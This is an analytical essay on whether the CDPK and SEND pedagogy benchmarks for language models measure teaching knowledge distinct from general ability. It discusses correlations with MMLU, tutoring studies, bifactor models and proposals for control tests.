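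The scores also differ in format, since nearly all the knowledge scores come from short answers and nearly all the tutoring scores from written replies. Differences in format lower correlations between other benchmarks too. To separate the effect of format from a difference between teaching knowledge and tutoring ability, a study would have to test teaching knowledge in written form or test another ability with the same judge. If the judge scored a model's written answers about tax law much as it scored the model's tutoring, it would probably be rewarding good writing. None of the studies described here ran either test.

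Google's LearnLM gives some evidence that the difference between knowledge and tutoring results isn't only due to scoring. In the study by Shi and colleagues, LearnLM 2.0 Flash scored 59 on tutoring, against 41 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the closest general-purpose model. In the previous generation, LearnLM had scored only 3.5 points higher than Gemini on CDPK and slightly lower on SEND. Training for teaching seems to have changed how the model tutors much more than how it scores on tests of pedagogical knowledge. The tutoring and knowledge scores come from different generations of the models, which weakens the comparison. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash was itself the judge, so bias towards its own replies can't explain LearnLM's lead in tutoring.

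The judge's marks were also close to those of human experts. On a sample of 300 replies from three models, the judge and the experts agreed on about 90% of the criteria. The judge put DeepSeek-V3 a point ahead of Claude-3.7 Sonnet, while the experts put Claude slightly ahead. Both placed LearnLM at least 13 points behind. An automatic judge this accurate can probably tell good tutors from mediocre ones, but not rank the best.

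### What pupils learn

Ratings of replies are only a stand-in for learning. A pupil may learn more from a blunt correction than from a question that raters admire. Pupils' later results would be the strongest criterion, but very little work on language models has used them. Edgell and colleagues cite a 2025 trial with 165 participants by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British education company. Pupils whose tutoring involved LearnLM did 5.5% better at solving problems on their own than pupils with human tutors alone. But a trial of one model can't show whether knowledge scores predict learning, because that requires comparing many models with different scores.

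Some benchmarks measure learning automatically. *TeachBench* (2026) scores a model by how much a student's results improve after instruction, using questions based on China's university entrance exam. The largest gain in mathematics was 7.63 points. *TeachBench* describes teaching ability as separate from problem solving. In such automated tests, the student is usually another language model. This student never gets bored or discouraged and may already know the material, so its gains may not predict a child's well.

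Records of real pupils' answers provide another check that does not depend on opinions about good teaching. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 million answers from 5,000 American pupils to test how well four models could predict pupils' responses to mathematics questions. The best model identified which of two questions pupils found harder 68.6% of the time. But all four did worse than chance at identifying which of two questions better separated strong pupils from weak ones, which matters when choosing test questions. They also predicted far too often that pupils would answer correctly. Llama-3.3 70B predicted the result correctly for 85.4% of right answers but only 12.6% of wrong ones.

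A tutor with that bias would miss most of the pupils who need help. The models were not especially weak, so knowing theories of learning does not seem to enable a model to predict accurately what pupils will actually do. However, Worden and colleagues did not test the models' pedagogical knowledge, and four models would be too few to establish a correlation.

No study seems to have tested CDPK or SEND against tutoring ratings or pupils' learning while properly controlling for general ability. OpenLearnLM comes closest. Singh and colleagues did not check whether training their model to do better on CDPK also made it a better tutor.

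Separate studies have already scored some of the same models on CDPK and on the tutoring test by Shi and colleagues. GPT-4o and Claude-3.7 Sonnet are only 1.5 points apart on CDPK, but on the tutoring test Claude scored 72.5 and GPT-4o 48.2. Qwen-2.5 7B also did better than GPT-4o as a tutor, despite scoring about 12 points lower on CDPK. Three models are too few to prove much, and the versions may differ between the studies. But these gaps are large enough that a school should not choose between two tutors on the basis of their CDPK scores alone.

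Until someone runs the full comparison, we won't know whether CDPK predicts good teaching, or whether it does so better than MMLU. Both could be true. Among human teachers, knowledge of how to teach mathematics was associated with better support for pupils, while knowledge of mathematics was not. But teachers also have years of training in how to behave in a classroom, whereas a language model can learn to pass the exam without learning to hold back the answer from a pupil.

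## How to test and design a specialised benchmark

Shared variance helps researchers who want a single number for a model's overall ability, because every benchmark then provides evidence about it. The developer of a specialised benchmark instead needs to remove the shared variance and show that some reliable variance remains.

### Three tools that use the overlap

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and predict

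$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

This is the curve from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 by definition. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 85%. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Researchers can use it to compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

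Some scores differ consistently from the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and Gemini models did so on one that uses images. These gaps count as noise in an index, but a specialised benchmark is designed to measure them. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

BenchPress, the score predictor built by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, describes each model by two numbers instead of one. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, it predicted the model's other public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. With a five-point margin for close scores, its predictions preserved 92.1% of the rankings between pairs of models. The developer of a new benchmark could use such a tool as a baseline. If it predicted CDPK scores about as accurately as CDPK's chance error allows, running CDPK would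 add very little.

The third tool shortens benchmarks. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used the answers of more than 5,000 models to select the most informative questions, about 3% of the 28,632 in six benchmarks. Answers to these questions were enough to reconstruct the score on each full benchmark with an average error of 1.24 points. The same approach could damage a specialised benchmark. If only thirty CDPK questions depended on teaching knowledge and the rest on general ability, the thirty would look uninformative, and the short version might leave them out.

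### Making predictions before collecting scores

Many benchmark papers give little evidence about what their scores mean. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of validity | 53.4% |
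| Compares results with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. The figures are also approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The CDPK paper is better than most by these standards because it reports margins of error and a rough human baseline, but like about two-thirds of the papers, it doesn't compare its benchmark with others.

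Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, measuring its components separately and testing for unwanted abilities that affect the score. Freiesleben argues that researchers should also map how the ability relates to others before they write any questions, and supports this by comparing three accounts of validity. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, the ability must exist inside the model and cause its scores, which is hard to show for something as broad as reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence justifies a particular use of the scores, but their account gives little help in deciding what the ability is. Freiesleben therefore prefers the third account, Cronbach and Meehl's network of expected relations.

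For reasoning, Freiesleben would start from a theory of human abilities that places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. For CDPK, the starting theory could be Shulman's distinction between kinds of teachers' knowledge. Either theory might be wrong for language models, as Freiesleben accepts for reasoning, but even a wrong theory is useful if its predictions are definite enough to fail. One such prediction is that CDPK will correlate with SEND at least 0.05 more than with an equally long test of school subjects. Predicting only that CDPK will correlate with SEND is too weak, because nearly all benchmarks correlate.

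### Starting from a blueprint

In *A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark*, Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) built a Russian-language test of teaching knowledge using evidence-centred design. Developers using this method first decide what they want to claim about a test-taker, then what evidence would support the claim, and then write questions to produce that evidence. The test's plan covered both content areas, such as classroom management, and levels of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, which range from remembering facts to creating something new.

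*Pioneering Psychometrics-Based Assessment of Large Language Models in Education*, from the HSE Institute of Education, reports that GPT-4 answered 39.2% of the questions correctly in a pilot. It did better on questions that required understanding than on those that required applying knowledge or recalling facts. The institute concludes that GPT-4 relies on memorised information, but its weak recall doesn't fit that conclusion well. The blueprint strengthens the claim about what the test covers, but the pilot included only one model, so it can't show whether the test ranks models differently from a general benchmark.

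For CDPK, the expert chose the questions first and then labelled them by area, such as assessment or theories of education, so the balance between areas depends partly on what the Chilean exams happened to contain. A blueprint would fix that balance in advance and allow more precise predictions. For example, one might predict that scores on theories of education would track MMLU's psychology scores more closely than scores on classroom management would.

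### A control test from the same exams

CDPK and SEND share their examiners, translator and prompt, so a useful control would share these too but test something other than teaching knowledge. The subject questions that Lelièvre and colleagues excluded fit this description. The team removed roughly 8,800 questions. Some were duplicates or faulty, but the rest probably include a few thousand on mathematics, history and other subjects. Someone would have to extract these again from the exam papers, because the published dataset contains only the questions the team kept.

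The control test needs to match SEND in length and reliability, since it would correlate less with CDPK simply because it was shorter or noisier. It should also have the same mix of subjects and school levels as CDPK and go through the same filters. Mathematics needs particular care, since a control full of algebra could make CDPK look distinctive only because of the algebra.

If CDPK correlated with this control at 0.94, as it does with SEND, that would be strong evidence against a separate knowledge of teaching, while a correlation of 0.85 would be evidence for it. A standard test for two correlations that share a variable would require at least about 20 independent models to distinguish 0.85 from 0.94, and about 55 to distinguish 0.90 from 0.94.

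A stricter version of the test compares results across subjects. Suppose models answer questions on mathematics, teaching mathematics, history and teaching history. A researcher would predict each model's score on teaching mathematics from its mathematics score, do the same for history, and then correlate the two sets of differences between actual and predicted scores. If the models that are better than predicted at teaching mathematics also tend to be better than predicted at teaching history, the two teaching scores share something that subject knowledge doesn't explain.

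That something could still be a sense of what Chilean examiners regard as good teaching, which the subject questions would not reveal. The teaching questions that Li and colleagues collected from American, Chinese and Indian exams would help to check this. If the leftover also appears in those exams, it is unlikely to be a Chilean convention.

### Answering without the question

A model can gain marks on a multiple-choice test by spotting the likely answer. Lelièvre and colleagues checked whether the position of the right answer mattered, but they don't report testing models on the four options alone. One of CDPK's options about attachment describes "a bond that must be stable and continuous to ensure proper development". This is the right answer and it sounds like a textbook, so a model might choose it without seeing the question.

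Guessing would give 25% on such a test, so a score above about 28% with 899 questions, or about 31% with SEND's 220, would be more than luck. A high score would not prove that the questions are bad, since someone who knows Bowlby's work could recognise his view from the options. If models do equally well on the subject questions from the options alone, the examiners probably write recognisable right answers whatever the topic.

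Researchers can then control for the options-only score as well as a general benchmark. If the leftover agreement between CDPK and SEND disappears, it came from a skill at choosing options that both tests measure. If it remains, that would be evidence that both measure teaching knowledge, though careful reading could still explain it. To check for that, researchers could give the questions to experienced teachers and to graduates with no training in teaching. Questions that both groups answer equally well are poor evidence of teaching knowledge, and the one about Soledad and the seeds might be among them.

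### Which models to test

The ideal sample consists of models with similar general ability and different training, because differences in specialised knowledge are then easier to see. But the scores of such models are also close together, so chance error makes up a larger share of the variation. At 75% accuracy, reducing the binomial standard error to one percentage point takes about 1,900 questions, more than CDPK and SEND have together. A practical compromise is to use a wide range of models, adjust statistically for general ability, and check whether the result also holds among models with similar general scores.

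Models from one developer are not independent, and survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If $n$ models come in groups of average size $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between models in the same group, the effective number of models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The 97 models in the CDPK study come from 17 companies, so $m$ is 5.7. They give about as much information as 29 independent models if $\rho$ is 0.5, and about as much as 20 if it is 0.8.

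A model's origin matters even on large leaderboards. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models, many of them modified copies of a few originals, on six benchmarks. The contributor accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture. Another twenty Llama variants would therefore add much less to a study of CDPK than a few models from developers it doesn't yet include.

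### One general factor and several specific ones

Partial correlation treats an MMLU score as if it were general ability itself. A bifactor model avoids this by estimating general ability from all the tests at once. Every answer depends on a general factor and on one specific factor, as in the analysis by Hill and colleagues of teachers' mathematical knowledge. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_g\theta_g + a_s\theta_s - b)}}$$

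where $\theta_g$ is the model's general ability, $\theta_s$ its specific ability, $b$ sets the question's difficulty, and $a_g$ and $a_s$ measure how much the question depends on each ability. Take a question with $b=0$, $a_g=1$ and $a_s=0.5$, and two models that both have a general ability of 1. If their specific abilities are 1 and −1, their chances of answering correctly are 82% and 62%.

Researchers should report how much of the variance in the total score is both reliable and specific. Suppose a researcher splits CDPK into ten blocks of about 90 questions, and each block has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor. The table shows how the variance of the total score divides for two possible loadings on a teaching factor.

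| Loading of each block on the teaching factor | General | Specific to teaching | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.4% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 84.5% | 11.9% | 3.6% |

The upper row would be evidence against a separate construct, and the lower row would be evidence for one, but researchers have not agreed on a threshold between them.

Even a small share of variance specific to a benchmark can matter to a school. If CDPK correlates with general ability at 0.95, general ability accounts for 90% of the variance in its scores and chance error for about 2%, which leaves 8% that is reliable and specific to CDPK. CDPK scores have a standard deviation of 10.9 points, so this 8% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points among models of equal general ability. Two such models could easily differ by four or five points.

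Omega hierarchical is the share of variance in a total score that comes from the general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac estimated it at 0.94 for the total score on 12 tests, even though the general factor accounted for only about two-thirds of the variance in the individual tests. Adding up tests strengthens what they share and averages out much of the rest, so a total score is a poor measure of specialised knowledge.

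A weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing also remained, with an average loading of 0.50. Similarly, scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) were still correlated after allowing for a general factor, probably because both tests draw on factual knowledge. Hardy and colleagues also found that larger models did better on the part of MMLU-Pro that general ability did not explain.

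CDPK and SEND are both knowledge tests, so in a bifactor model with only a general factor and a teaching factor, the teaching factor could reflect broad factual knowledge rather than knowledge of teaching. The model also needs a knowledge factor, estimated from MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the Chilean subject questions. If adding it shrank the teaching factor to almost nothing, CDPK would be a good test of general knowledge but would measure little that is specific to teaching.

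A good statistical fit is not enough to establish a factor. Hardy and colleagues shuffled questions between benchmarks at random and found that flexible statistical models could still fit the resulting meaningless groups well. A researcher could shuffle the CDPK, SEND and subject questions in the same way. A real teaching factor should explain more variance with the true labels than with nearly all the shuffled ones, and the result should repeat in language model families left out of the analysis.

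Reliability figures also need this kind of check. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports omega values of at least 0.7 for a personality test, which is usually considered acceptable, even though the underlying factor model fitted the answers badly.

### Using the public dataset

CDPK and SEND could be compared with general benchmarks almost immediately, because Desai and colleagues have published their 53 models' answers on 56 benchmarks. They suggest that developers run a new benchmark on some of the same models. The two tests have 1,119 scored questions in total, so running all 53 models would take about 59,000 one-letter answers. The models should receive the questions without solved examples, as they did for the other benchmarks, because differences in the prompt could otherwise be mistaken for differences in knowledge.

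The relabelling test, which checks whether a benchmark fits one label better than another, could then compare the labels "teaching" and "knowledge". SEND should not be the only other benchmark under the teaching label, because it shares so much with CDPK. If exams from other countries were added under that label, a positive result would suggest that teaching knowledge is a separate construct, and a result near zero or below would suggest that CDPK measures general knowledge.

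On ordinary scores, however, general ability would probably push both averages so high that they differed by only a few hundredths. It would be better to remove the first principal component, calculated without the teaching tests, and repeat the comparison on the leftover scores. The original test ignores the signs of correlations, which is a problem when they are small. With 31 independent families, the correlation between two unrelated sets of scores has an average size of about 0.15. The leftover scores therefore need a version of the test that keeps the signs.

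Although the dataset is large for this field, its 31 families are still few for this purpose. A partial correlation between CDPK and another teaching test would have to reach about 0.36 to be distinguishable from zero, above the rough estimate of 0.30 for CDPK and SEND. An unclear result would therefore not show that teaching knowledge is inseparable from general knowledge.

### Predicting good tutoring

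The last step is to check whether adding CDPK scores to MMLU-Pro scores improves predictions of tutoring ratings. Human raters should judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Every model should receive detailed teaching instructions, because a simple prompt can hide a model's ability to tutor.

A study would need about 70 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting that adding CDPK raised the share of variance explained in tutoring from 36% to 43%. With 20 models, the increase would be statistically significant only if the share reached about 49%.

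Comparing selected pairs would need fewer models. A researcher could find 15 pairs of models with nearly equal MMLU-Pro scores but very different CDPK scores, and ask teachers which model in each pair tutors better. If CDPK were irrelevant, the model with the higher CDPK score would win about half the time. If it won in 12 or more pairs, that would be good evidence that CDPK adds something beyond MMLU-Pro, provided that the pairs came from different families. Seven or eight wins would suggest that it adds little, although so few pairs could miss a small effect.

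### Whether to keep a redundant benchmark

Lelièvre and colleagues give several reasons, some better than others, to keep CDPK even if it fails these tests and ranks models almost exactly as MMLU-Pro does.

The best argument for a specialised teaching benchmark is that its questions are about teaching. A ministry that plans to use a model for lesson planning can read the questions it got wrong and see whether they concern assessment, classroom management or child development. An MMLU-Pro score can't provide that detail, however well it predicts the total score on the teaching benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that benchmarks influence what developers choose to improve.

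A benchmark can also help schools choose among small, cheap models, which may lack published scores on general tests. Lelièvre and colleagues list prices beside the scores. In their results, the 15 weakest models varied more from subject to subject than the 15 strongest, but the weak models all did best in the same two categories, technology and general teaching. The greater variation might mean that a single general score describes weak models less well, or it may only mean that the questions in those two categories are easier.

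Fresh questions were a good reason for the benchmark in 2025, but developers can now train on them. Chile holds the exam every year, so questions from newer exams could replace them. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private to prevent developers from training on them.

Redundant benchmarks can also reveal unusual models. A correlation of 0.95 describes typical models, and a model built for education may not be typical. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's warning about its capabilities index (ECI) that narrow models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". The study's data include 12,668 entries from academic evaluations, and none is a model adapted for education. If researchers rarely test such models, a high correlation is weak evidence about them. Testing an unusual model on CDPK is much less trouble than adopting the wrong one.

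The main problem with a redundant benchmark is that people misread it. A head teacher who sees 90% for "pedagogy" may conclude that the model teaches well. Several redundant benchmarks can also look like independent confirmation. If a report on educational AI averages CDPK, SEND and three similar tests, the average may mostly measure general ability. Developers may then work on raising that average instead of improving how their models tutor.

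### Choosing questions without fooling oneself

A developer who learns that a benchmark correlates too closely with MMLU-Pro may be tempted to delete the questions most responsible. This will lower the correlation whether or not the remaining questions measure anything distinct. Suppose CDPK correlates with a general test at 0.95 and has a reliability of 0.98. If the deletions leave a noisier test with a reliability of 0.80, the correlation falls to

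$$0.95 \times \sqrt{0.80/0.98} = 0.86$$

although the construct is the same. Questions with wrong or disputable answers would be the most likely to survive, since general ability doesn't help with them. A developer who reports a lower correlation should therefore report the reliability as well.

Choosing questions by an outside standard is safer. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) weighted each question to make the overall scores rank models by how helpful their answers were. They learned the weights from small and medium-sized models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, the rank correlation with helpfulness rose from 0.15 to 0.71. Using only the most relevant of 52 tasks gave 0.49, so much of the gain came from leaving out irrelevant tasks.

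The helpfulness rankings came from reward models, not people. With another reward model as the standard, the weighted scores reached only 0.33. The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, though 20 models could be enough if there were a way to know which ones to pick. CDPK and SEND have far too few models and questions to learn reliable weights from tutoring ratings.

For a benchmark of this size, it makes more sense to choose questions by a blueprint, remove faulty ones without looking at their effect on the correlation, and test the final set on model families not used in the selection. The leaderboard could then show each model's CDPK score beside the score that general benchmarks predict. A school could ignore a gap of one point, but a gap of six points that persisted on new questions would be a good reason to examine the model more closely.
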